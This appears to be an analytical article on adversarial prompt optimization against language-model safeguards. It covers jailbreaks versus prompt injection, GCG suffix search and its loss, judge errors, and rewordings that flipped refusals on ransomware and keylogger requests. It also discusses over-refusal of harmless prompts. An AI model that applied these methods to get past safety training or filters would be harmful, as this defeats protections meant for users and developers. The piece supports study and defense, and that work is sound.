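# What the search trajectories of adversarial prompt optimization reveal about model safeguards

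## What a record of attack attempts contains and what it can show

Adversarial prompt optimization means changing the text given to a language model, step by step, until the model does something its developers tried to prevent. Security researchers do this to find weaknesses before other people do. A search trajectory is the ordered record of every prompt that a person or program tried, with the model's response or a score for each. Published attacks often include only the prompt that worked. The trajectory also includes near misses, which researchers can use to investigate where a safeguard fails and what kinds of changes make it fail.

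After its first stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, and it will continue a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. In a later stage, called safety training, developers use examples and graded responses to teach the model to refuse, or decline, certain requests. This training makes some responses likely and others unlikely, but it doesn't add a rule that forbids an answer, so the model can refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt the next.

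Many developers also place a separate filter beside the model. Often this is a second model, called a guard, which labels the user's prompt or the finished response as harmful or harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that this extra layer is needed because safety training does not cover every risk of a particular application. Safeguards include trained refusal, filters, and whatever keeps a model from obeying an intruder.

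### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that safety training taught it to refuse, while a prompt injection gets it to follow the wrong person's instructions. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) illustrates injection with an email assistant. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's search query and the contents of the inbox as one run of text, so a spammer can send an email telling the model to list that email first. Safety training gives the model no reason to refuse, because listing an email first is harmless in itself. The failure is that the model follows the spammer's instructions instead of the developer's and user's.

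Developers cannot close this gap as they would an ordinary software vulnerability. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the usual countermeasures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

"Prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are easy to confuse, partly because they are defined by different things. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing the first when they meant the second. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, in which attacker text overrides the trusted instructions of an application or user. If there are no such instructions to override, a prompt is not an injection, however it is phrased. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026)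 draws a similar distinction based on the task requested. In a direct injection, the user asks for something that safety training permits but a higher-priority instruction forbids, such as revealing a company's pricing method, whereas a jailbreak asks for something forbidden in every context. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks well and still be vulnerable to injection.

A flip means something different in a jailbreak record than in an injection record. In a jailbreak, the model switches from refusing to complying, which is evidence of what content it withholds. An injection record may contain no refusal, because the model switches from the developer's task to the attacker's. That flip is evidence of how the model ranks the sources of its instructions.

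### One attack as a four-step loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tests 12 published defenses, describes most adaptive attacks as one loop. The attacker proposes one or more prompts, scores them against the target model, selects the promising ones, and updates the source of the next proposals. The loop fits both a program that swaps single tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and a person typing into a chat window, but the two leave very different records.

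| Kind of search | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | Token changes suggested by the model's internal derivatives | Target loss of each candidate | The candidate with the lowest loss | The new current prompt |
| Evolutionary | New prompts, with the parents they came from | Target loss or a judge's grade | The survivors | The next population |
| Model-guided | A new prompt, with any reasoning the attacking model wrote | The target's reply and a judge's grade | The attempts worth building on | A longer history to read, or changed weights if the attacker is itself in training |
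| Human | The submitted text | The target's reply; in a game, a win or a loss | Usually no entry | Usually no entry |

The target loss in the table is a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening, usually one that agrees to the request. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The last two columns are nearly empty for human attackers because selection and updating happen in the attacker's head, so a reader of the log has to infer them from what the attacker reuses in the next attempt.

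The kinds of attack also overlap. Nasr and colleagues ran an evolutionary search in which a language model generated the variations. Their reinforcement-learning attack updated the weights of a language model that was also given the scores of earlier attempts.

The score recorded for each attempt depends on the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with full access can compute derivatives and inspect the model's internal state, one with partial access sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and the third sees only the finished text. With full or partial access, the attacker can measure a slight drop in the probability of refusal even when the model would still refuse. An attacker who sees only text may find little difference between one refusal and the next.

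More access to the model does not always produce a fuller record, though. The best-known gradient-guided method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), optimizes a string added after the request. In its usual configuration, it scores 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, which produces 256,000 loss values. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that GCG generates only one response, at the very end. Its record therefore contains very little information about how the model responds to the attack.

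Much of even this material is never published. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a public archive for comparing attacks, which stores one prompt, one response, a verdict and some counts for each goal. A sample entry records 30 queries to the target and a jailbreak on the fifth, but leaves out the four failed prompts that came first, which would show what the last edit changed. Chao and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to reproduce successful attacks and test defenses on them, and the successful prompts are enough for that.

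Toyer and colleagues kept much more in their log of an online game, which holds the text of each attack, the model's full response, numbers identifying attacker and defender, and a timestamp. A reader can therefore rebuild each player's sequence of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, add that records of individual attempts make a reported success rate easier to interpret.

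### The boundary and the path

If the same prompt can draw different responses, the natural description of a safeguard is a probability. Write $x$ for a prompt and $R$ for the set of all responses that count as refusals. Then

$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in R} P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$. Choose a threshold, say one half. The decision boundary is where $p(x)$ crosses it. Since text changes in jumps, there may be no prompt that sits exactly on the threshold, and in practice one finds the boundary between neighbors: two prompts a single edit apart, with $p$ above the threshold for one and below it for the other. For an injection the same definition works with "keeps to the developer's instructions" in place of "refuses".

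Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible refusals, so researchers use proxies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sums the probabilities of a fixed list of typical refusal phrases, computing each as the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a single opening, which accounted for about 88% of a small Llama model's refusals on a set of 11,000 labeled prompts. It scored 0.764 at distinguishing refusals from other responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A proxy like this takes little computation and changes smoothly, but an attack can lower the probability of one common opening while the model still refuses in other words. The alternative is to send the prompt many times and count how often the model refuses.

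The threshold is also a choice, and one half is not obviously the right one. With that threshold, a prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time counts as far inside the refusing region, even though the safeguard may fail to stop it on a service where anyone can retry.

A search trajectory samples this landscape unevenly. It starts from one wording of one request and reaches only the prompts its proposal method can generate, so a search that edits only a suffix doesn't test rephrasings of the request itself. Selection then concentrates later attempts around prompts that scored well, which makes the share of refusals in the log a poor guide to the share among similar prompts in general. Most searches also stop at the first success, so the record tends to contain many refused prompts and a single successful one. It doesn't show whether the model would also comply with many prompts similar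 to the successful one, or with almost none.

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, also treats refusal as a local boundary, but fixed the edits in advance. Heverin altered each refused prompt 25 times, using five set types of change, without looking at the results along the way. Flip rates from such a design have a meaningful denominator, so they estimate how often that sort of change, applied to that sort of prompt, gets past the model.

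A trajectory can't support such an estimate. It can show that a given kind of search can cross the safeguard's boundary, and roughly how much searching that took. Its final steps may also include two similar prompts on opposite sides of the boundary, a pair that a fixed set of edits could easily miss.

### When an unchanged prompt flips

Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 95% of the time, and someone sends the same prompt 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses every time is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so the chance that it answers at least once is about 92%.

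Now suppose that each of the 50 attempts uses a different edit and that none of the edits has any effect. By the same arithmetic, 92% of such searches would still end in a flip, and a reader of the log would naturally credit the last edit. A flip after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused it until someone has repeated the unedited prompt under the same conditions, with the same number of attempts and the same judge.

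Nguyen and colleagues ran this control. They took 50 harmful requests that Llama 2-7B had refused on a single try and sent each one 100 times, unchanged, at the default randomness setting of a common program for running models. When a language model scored the responses using a published guide, 50% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer. An informal reading by hand put the figure near 42%. Those percentages count requests, not responses, and the difference also matters for the formula. If half the requests have no chance of an answer and the other half have a 10% chance on each try, the average chance is 5%. Using that average, the formula predicts that 92% of the requests will be answered at least once in 50 tries, but only about half will be.

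Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how common unstable prompts are. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) under 20 settings each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next token is. He labeled each response as a refusal, a half-answer or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label at least once, depending on the model, but many of those changes were between refusal and half-answer. Counting half-answers as refusals, which leaves only changes to or from full compliance, lowers the average from 24.9% to 11.4%.

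Responses can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. In Larsen's data, 5–12% of requests changed label between runs at that setting, partly because the judge was inconsistent. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains the remaining variation. The order in which a computer adds numbers depends on which requests it processes together, and the resulting rounding difference can change one token, after which the rest of the response diverges. In that paper's experiments, only 12–58% of responses were identical from run to run, and 1.0–4.3% of verdicts flipped. The effect is small compared with that of ordinary sampling, but it is large enough to undermine an argument based on one changed token and one changed reply.

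A control needs more repeats than intuition suggests. If a model has a 14% chance of answering a prompt, it will still refuse 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty refusals in a row therefore don't establish that the model reliably refused the prompt from the start.

Beyer and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether searches make progress. They ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, saved every intermediate prompt, and later sampled many responses to each. With 50 responses per prompt, most methods' later prompts elicited harmful answers about as often as their first. Only GCG improved its prompts consistently, and PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, did so to a lesser extent. For the other methods, much of the apparent progress may come from making more attempts. One of these, an evolutionary method called AutoDAN, had little left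 to gain on two of the models because its handwritten starting templates already worked so well.

Edits to the prompt still matter. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 responses to the plain request succeeded on 46% of goals, while sampling 50 responses to a prompt that GCG had optimized for 250 steps succeeded on 79%. The 33-point difference is a fairer measure of what the search accomplished than the 79% alone.

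### When the judge is wrong

Whether a log records a flip depends on the judge that scored the response. The crudest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. This method can badly overcount successes, as Nguyen and colleagues show with attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Phrase matching credited these attacks with success in 96.0% of cases, which ranked them first of eight attacks, while a language-model judge credited them in 2.7%, which ranked them last. In a review of 50 final responses from one of the three target models, 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

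Language models judge whether an attack succeeded more accurately than phrase matching does, at least on ordinary material. In 2024, Chao and colleagues compared six judges with expert labels on 300 examples. Phrase matching wrongly reported success for 64.2% of the examples that experts had labeled harmless. The best judge, a prompted Llama 3 model, did so for 11.6% and missed 5.5% of the harmful examples.

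*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much less encouraging. It compares four established judges with human labels on 6,642 responses, most of them produced by attacks, and finds accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced sample. An earlier automatic judge had already flagged all of these responses as harmful, so the sample lacked the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The figure therefore describes the contested cases, but those are the cases a search collects.

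A search collects false successes because it selects for the judge's errors as well as the model's weaknesses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. Over 50 independent harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, about 64%. The effect is stronger if the judge's grade also steers the search, since prompts that happen to produce misleading responses are kept and used to generate new ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks from start to finish and found that human ratings of the responses' harmfulness stayed roughly flat. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate, which draws very many responses to randomly altered prompts, had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

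Beyer and colleagues found that as GCG optimized prompts against Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused less often, but the responses that were not refusals became no more harmful. On that evidence, a flip marks a change in whether the model refuses and doesn't measure the quality of what it then provides.

A judge can also miss successful attacks. Feng and colleagues found in 2026 that guard models can pass a harmful response because part of it reads like a refusal. In two widely used training datasets, responses that sound like refusals almost always carry the label "harmless", and guards appear to learn the wording as a shortcut. The weakness varied considerably between guards, and two whose training data included more varied safe responses showed little of it. When a guard used as the judge makes this mistake, the log records a refusal where the model had begun to comply, and the boundary appears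 further out than it is. When a guard used as the filter makes it, the harmful response reaches the user.

Heverin coded "partial compliance" as a separate category because of mixed responses like these, which decline but still give away something useful. A two-way label forces each one to count as either refusal or compliance, and that choice can create or erase a flip. Saving the full responses at least lets a second judge read them later. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors, which is practical for a list of successes but much less so for every reply in a long trajectory.

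## Which small rewordings flip a refusal

Heverin tested how often models still refuse a request after it is reworded, using 66 requests that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that its GPT-4o had refused. The requests were for ransomware messages, keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types), malware code and various other harmful outputs. Heverin reworded each request 25 times and coded every response by hand. The rewordings gave the model a role, changed the scope or level of detail, added limits such as keeping the answer general, made the request hypothetical, or asked for concepts instead of procedures.

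Both models usually kept refusing. GPT-4.1 flipped to partial or full compliance in 87 of 1,649 runs (5.28%), and GPT-4o did so in 71 of 1,625 (4.37%). About seven in ten flips were to full compliance. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

### A few fragile requests

An average of 5% could mean that every request is slightly fragile or that a few are very fragile. Suppose that every rewording of every request had the same 5.28% chance of a flip, independently of the rest. The share of GPT-4.1 requests with at least one flip in 25 rewordings would then be

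$$1-(1-0.0528)^{25}\approx 0.74.$$

The same calculation for GPT-4o predicts that 67% of requests would flip at least once. Heverin found that only 31.8% did for GPT-4.1 and 27.7% for GPT-4o. Those percentages represent 21 requests to GPT-4.1 and 18 to GPT-4o, compared with the roughly 49 and 44 expected if flips were spread evenly. The flips therefore cluster in fewer requests. The 21 requests to GPT-4.1 flipped about four times each, or in 17% of their rewordings, while the model refused the other 45 every time. A tester with a fixed number of runs would therefore find more requests that flip by trying more requests, with fewer rewordings of each.

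Heverin also measures instability with entropy. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of refusal, partial compliance and full compliance in a set of responses, the measure is

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

The entropy of the responses, in bits, is zero when they all fall into one category and about 1.585 when the three categories are equally common. Over all runs, it is 0.346 for GPT-4.1 and 0.293 for GPT-4o. These pooled values can't show whether flips cluster in certain requests, because they depend only on each category's overall share. When entropy is calculated separately for each request, the median is zero for both models because most requests never flip.

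What makes some requests fragile? Heverin's answer is that the kind of output matters more than the phrasing. The evidence on phrasing is a statistic called Cramér's V, which is 0 when the type of rewording has no relation to the outcome and 1 when it fully determines it. It was 0.088 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 for GPT-4o. The flip rates vary much more by output:

| Output requested | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
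|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Other or mixed | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Malware code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Heverin does not report how many requests each group contained, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. One breakdown that reproduces every rate in the table has a single ransomware request, three keylogger requests, four malware requests and 57 or 58 others. In that case the 24.0% would be six flips in 25 rewordings of one request, and no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of asking for ransomware text from the peculiarities of that request. The zeros would be unremarkable too, because if 31.8% of requests are fragile whatever they ask for, a random four would include no fragile ones about 22% of the time. Larger groups would also fit the table, so this breakdown is only one possibility. Heverin also gives no Cramér's V for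 output type, so the two influences can't be compared on a common scale.

### Did the rewording cause the flips?

Heverin checked that each original request was refused but does not report sending it again unchanged. Without that control, sampling noise could explain why the fragile requests to GPT-4.1 flipped about four times each. If the model answered a request 17% of the time regardless of wording, that request would also flip about four times, and the model would still refuse it in a single initial check 83% of the time.

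Flips that cluster in a few requests on the same subject could still come from sampling noise, which can produce that pattern without any rewording. Larsen sent identical requests under 20 settings and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

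One of Heverin's results does suggest that rewording had some effect. Outcomes differed between the five types of rewording by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.0012 for GPT-4.1 and 0.0087 for GPT-4o), whereas noise alone should produce flips at the same rate in every type. These p-values are only approximate because the test assumes that the runs are independent, and the clustering shows they are not.

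Some of the flips may also be correct decisions. Heverin intended the rewordings to preserve the meaning of the request, but two of the five types reduce what is requested. One adds limits, such as leaving out operational detail, and the other requests a conceptual description. A model that won't write malware but will explain in general terms what malware does has not necessarily failed, yet Heverin's coding can count the explanation as partial compliance. Without a flip rate for each type of rewording, we can't tell how many of the 158 flips are of this kind.

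Rewording a request to ask for an explanation instead of something usable, such as instructions or code, can eliminate almost all refusals. A side experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable. A language model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on all four tries. Based on how often the models refused the original requests, they would have answered about 29 on all four tries if the rewriting had made no difference.

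Jordan's calculation provides the baseline that Heverin's study lacks, but there is no control paraphrase that still asks for the usable content, so some of the effect could come from the new wording itself. The model also already wavered in all 265 cases, and none of them came from the clearly harmful prompts in Jordan's collection.

When Jordan sent refused requests again unchanged, only 1.9% to 15.0% of them drew mixed responses, depending on the model. These were production models from August 2026, including GPT-5.6. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so Heverin's percentages describe models that are several generations old and can't be taken as current flip rates. The clustering and the missing controls are likely to matter for newer models too.

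### Harmless requests that models refuse

Safeguards also make the opposite mistake of refusing requests that merely resemble harmful ones. These errors are useful for studying wording because the request was acceptable from the start. If a synonym turns a refusal into an answer, the reason can't be that the request became less harmful.

An evolutionary search can also find harmless prompts that a model refuses. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) keeps the prompts that come closest to being refused and builds new ones from them. Within five rounds, it had prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 75% of the time, and the scores rose smoothly over those rounds.

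Models can also refuse a harmless request but accept a paraphrase of it. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) paraphrased 2,000 harmless prompts to make a set of about 10,000. Models refused between 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 62.2% (Llama 2 13B) of the set. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7%, but 40.88% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.40% of Qwen 3's, according to a score that compares each refused prompt with the most similar accepted ones.

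The score is an indirect measure, however. It rises with differences in how the model represents and predicts the words of the two prompts, so it may partly reflect how far apart the prompts are. The paraphrases needed a similarity of only 0.60 to their originals, out of a maximum of 1, so some pairs may differ in meaning as well as wording.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran a more controlled test on eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. They sampled ten responses to each version, including the original. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. When they instead replaced a word that had little bearing on refusal, the rate changed by at most 2 points.

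This is good evidence that replacing one word can shift a refusal while the request stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations that affects whether it refuses, to choose the most sensitive word in each prompt, so the result doesn't show that most words would have this effect. Sensitivity also varies between models, whose rankings of the vocabulary agree only moderately.

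Adding a word can also make a model refuse. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated word for something harmful to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered, refusal rose by 10 to 49 points. To check whether the word had simply confused the models, they asked one of them, in a separate conversation, to pick out the word that didn't belong. Refusal rose even on prompts where that model picked correctly.

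Replacing a sensitive word also lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts, although the responses became at most slightly more harmful. Refusal therefore depends partly on vocabulary for both harmful and harmless prompts. The problem is easier to see with harmless prompts, because refusing them is always a mistake.

### How training attaches refusals to harmless content

A harmful request usually contains a good deal that is harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Asking for help and creating a video are both harmless, but safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal. They call the harmless parts refusal triggers and hypothesize that models learn to refuse them along with the harmful part.

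To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. They kept the result only if GPT-4o itself would answer it. They then trained two models to minimize a weighted sum,

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{refuse}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{answer}},$$

where $L_{\text{refuse}}$ falls as the model learns to refuse the harmful requests and $L_{\text{answer}}$ falls as it learns to answer ordinary ones. With $\alpha=1$, the training contains nothing but refusals, and the models refused most harmless requests of every kind. The runs with $\alpha=0.2$ are more informative. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused before and after that training. The Llama 3 model is an "uncensored" version, which rarely refused anything beforehand.

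| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content in new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several elements may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Xue and colleagues interpret the decline as the effect of moving away from the training requests, and the table supports this interpretation. But the second row suggests that triggers are more than phrases, since putting the same content into new words lowered refusal by less than one point in either model. Refusal fell more when the rewriting could leave out objects, people or actions. One trigger concerns legally and securely retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet. The models appear to have learned to refuse that situation,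 not just particular words for it.

This finding is compatible with the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which changing a single word had a strong effect. They replaced the word most closely tied to refusal, often one with harmful associations, whereas the triggers no longer contained openly harmful language. A model can react both to alarming words and to ordinary situations that appeared alongside a crime in its training examples.

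If training created the association, more training should be able to weaken it. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers. The Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of a set of school math problems after training with the general examples, but 0.99% after training with the trigger-based ones. Its refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from 99.85% to 59.21%, still far above the 16.83% before any safety training.

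The improvement came with a higher attack success rate. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the share that drew no stock refusal phrase rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. All these figures come from phrase matching, and training that leads a model to refuse arithmetic is unusually crude. The experiment shows that harmless content can come to trigger refusals, but it can't show how much of the overcaution in commercial models comes from this.

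The wording of the training responses also affects what a model refuses. Most refusals in safety datasets begin with a stock apology and then explain the problem. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts and trained otherwise identical models on different versions. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on both the apology and the explanation answered 39% of them. Training on the explanation alone raised this to 71%. It also raised the share of requests answered in one harmful set from 2% to 6%, while the share in another stayed at 2%.

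Kim and Kim found that a polite opening had much the same effect as the apology, even though it refused nothing. The model answered only 44% of the safe questions when every explanation began with the same thank-you, compared with 55% when the explanations used fifteen different ways of refusing. A fixed opening seems to encourage the model to choose its response based on superficial features of the request, perhaps because it can produce the opening without working out what is wrong. Explanations that named the specific action and its danger had the opposite effect, and the model answered 80% of the safe questions.

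Kim and Kim then added the stock apology only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to most other questions changed little. The results for the other four words were less clear. The share of questions about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen. Each percentage is based on 50 questions, so that six-point difference is three questions. A link between a stock refusal and a particular word is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

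### Separating wording, topic and intent

A model can refuse a request because of its alarming words, its subject or what the person wants to do. Harmful requests tend to have all three, so ordinary examples rarely show which one caused the refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares the effects of alarming words and harmful content using four groups of 120 prompts, which were harmful or harmless, with or without alarming words. In a logistic regression, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming words by about 9 (coefficient 2.20).

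The model was therefore much more sensitive to harm than to vocabulary, but vocabulary still had a considerable effect. The exact ratio is less certain because the groups came from different public datasets, which may also differ in style, length and severity.

Stating who is asking can also change how often a model refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests when a prefix invoked the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court. To check whether this depended on the exact phrasing, the study also tested paraphrases of the prefixes on 200 requests. For a Llama model, the two wordings of the lawyer prefix produced 11 and 12 refusals. For a model called Apertus, the paraphrase raised the number from 34 to 57. Both wordings increased refusals, so the effect didn't depend on one exact phrase, but its size varied substantially with the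 wording for Apertus.

A test needs harmful and harmless requests on the same subject to separate topic from intent. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs about politics. In each pair, one request is for manipulation or targeted persuasion, and the other is an acceptable request on the same topic. The goal was a model that refuses to produce propaganda but still answers civics questions.

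In one run with Qwen3-8B, training on refusals alone raised refusal of harmful political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised refusal of the safe questions in XSTest from 2% to 74%. Those questions were not about politics in particular, so learning to refuse one kind of request had made the model refuse much more widely.

In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless examples from the pairs. On 1,539 new pairs, refusal of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much harm answering those 64 could do.

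The result is the best evidence here that a model can learn to distinguish intent within a topic, and that ordinary refusal training may not teach it to. The result covers one topic and mainly one model. The same method generated both the training and test pairs, so the model may also have learned patterns specific to that method.

If an edit in a search trajectory changes one word and leaves the request intact, a repeatable flip shows that the refusal depends on vocabulary. If the edit removes the harmful purpose, the model should change its response, and the flip may show that the model's boundary is in the right place. Heverin's rewordings include edits that could do either. To tell a failure from a correct answer, a judge has to compare the response with both the reworded prompt and the aim of the original request.

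## Gradient-guided search: falling loss and delayed success

A gradient-guided search uses the model's derivatives to choose changes to a prompt, and it often ends with a string of word fragments that nobody would think to write. At every step it also records the target loss, which is meant to measure how close the model is to complying. Since 2024, several research groups have compared this loss with the model's actual responses and found that a falling loss is an unreliable sign of progress. This limits what anyone can conclude when such a search fails.

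### How GCG works

The standard method is GCG, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, an editable string of about 20 tokens. GCG optimizes the suffix to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it, rather than to produce a particular harmful answer. A model that has begun to agree will usually continue, and restating the request keeps the reply on the subject. If the target were a single agreeable word, a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke could also produce it.

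Write $x$ for the request with its suffix, and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ for the tokens of the chosen opening. The target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log P(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the model gives to one token of the opening, after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the opening. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the opening and grows as the opening becomes less likely. The probability of the whole opening is $e^{-\mathcal{L}(x)}$.

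The program tries to lower the loss by swapping tokens, but testing every token at every position would take far too long. Instead, it uses derivatives to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss. These estimates are rough, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and a swap is a large one, so the program uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random sample of candidates from the shortlist to get their true losses, and starts the next step from the candidate with the lowest loss.

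The original version keeps the best suffix from each new batch even if the previous suffix was better, so the loss can rise between steps. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes a version that always continues from the best suffix so far. Its recorded loss can never rise, so a smooth downward curve may partly reflect this rule.

GCG can look for a separate suffix for each request or for one suffix that works on many. To find a shared suffix, it combines the losses of several training requests, and researchers then test the suffix on new requests.

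Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two tasks. In the first, the model had to produce an exact piece of harmful text. On Llama-2 7B, an older gradient-guided method reached an average loss of 0.9 and succeeded on 3% of the texts, while GCG reached 0.3 and succeeded on 57%. Loss is a natural guide for this task because it measures the probability of the exact text that counts as success. In the second task, any reasonable attempt to carry out the request counted as success, so the target opening of the response was only a stand-in for compliance.

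### Working suffixes that the search discards

GCG normally reports only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun also tested the other candidates. For one search against Llama-2 7B, they plotted the candidates and marked which ones worked. A lower loss made success more likely, but some suffixes with a low loss failed and many with a higher loss succeeded.

Liao and Sun then repeated the test on 30 requests. The lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20% of them. When they tried every candidate that the search had evaluated, at least one worked on 77% of the requests. Those 23 requests had an average of about 12,300 different working suffixes each. Liao and Sun used the working suffixes to train a model, also called AmpleGCG, that writes new ones directly.

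The jump from 20% to 77% exaggerates how badly the loss performs, because it compares one attempt with a very large number of attempts. In a later test of the same procedure, each search supplied about 192,000 candidates. With that many candidates per search, roughly 6% worked on the requests that had any working suffix, and a candidate picked at random would succeed on about 5% of all 30 requests. The lowest-loss suffix, at 20%, did about four times as well. The loss is therefore useful for guiding the search but a poor way to choose a single suffix.

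Some of the successes may be errors by the judge. Liao and Sun counted a response as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase and the scoring model Beaver-Cost also flagged it. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that Beaver-Cost often flags harmless responses that aren't refusals. When they required a second, stricter judge to agree, the original AmpleGCG's success rate on 100 requests fell from 93% to 81%. Over 192,000 responses, even a low error rate could produce many false successes. But the judge did not make such errors on every request, since seven of the 30 had no recorded success among all their candidates. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because the model always produced its most probable token.

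*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (Neyroud and Corley, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a small experiment on LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in many parts of a response at once instead of writing from left to right. In the most successful attack, the share of searches that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended with one. In one example with ten candidates, the only one that worked had the third-highest loss. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only 50 requests and estimated the loss by random sampling, which can itself put candidates in the wrong order. The 11-point difference also can't come from a single run on 50 requests, because each request counts for two percentage points.

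### How a low loss can hide a refusal

Liao and Sun examined the low-loss suffixes that failed and found that the problem was usually the first token. The model gave high probabilities to the rest of the chosen opening, but its most likely first token was still a word such as "Sorry". Once it began that way, it went on to refuse.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that the chosen opening has ten tokens and the search is comparing two suffixes:

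| | First token | Each later token | Loss | Loss per token | Exact opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 5% | 99% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 4.6% |
| Suffix B | 70% | 70% | 3.57 | 0.36 | 2.8% |

GCG keeps suffix A because its loss is lower. But the model starts its response as intended only 5% of the time with suffix A, compared with 70% with suffix B. If most of suffix A's other 95% goes to refusal words, the model will nearly always refuse. The 99% figures for suffix A apply only after a first token that the model rarely chooses.

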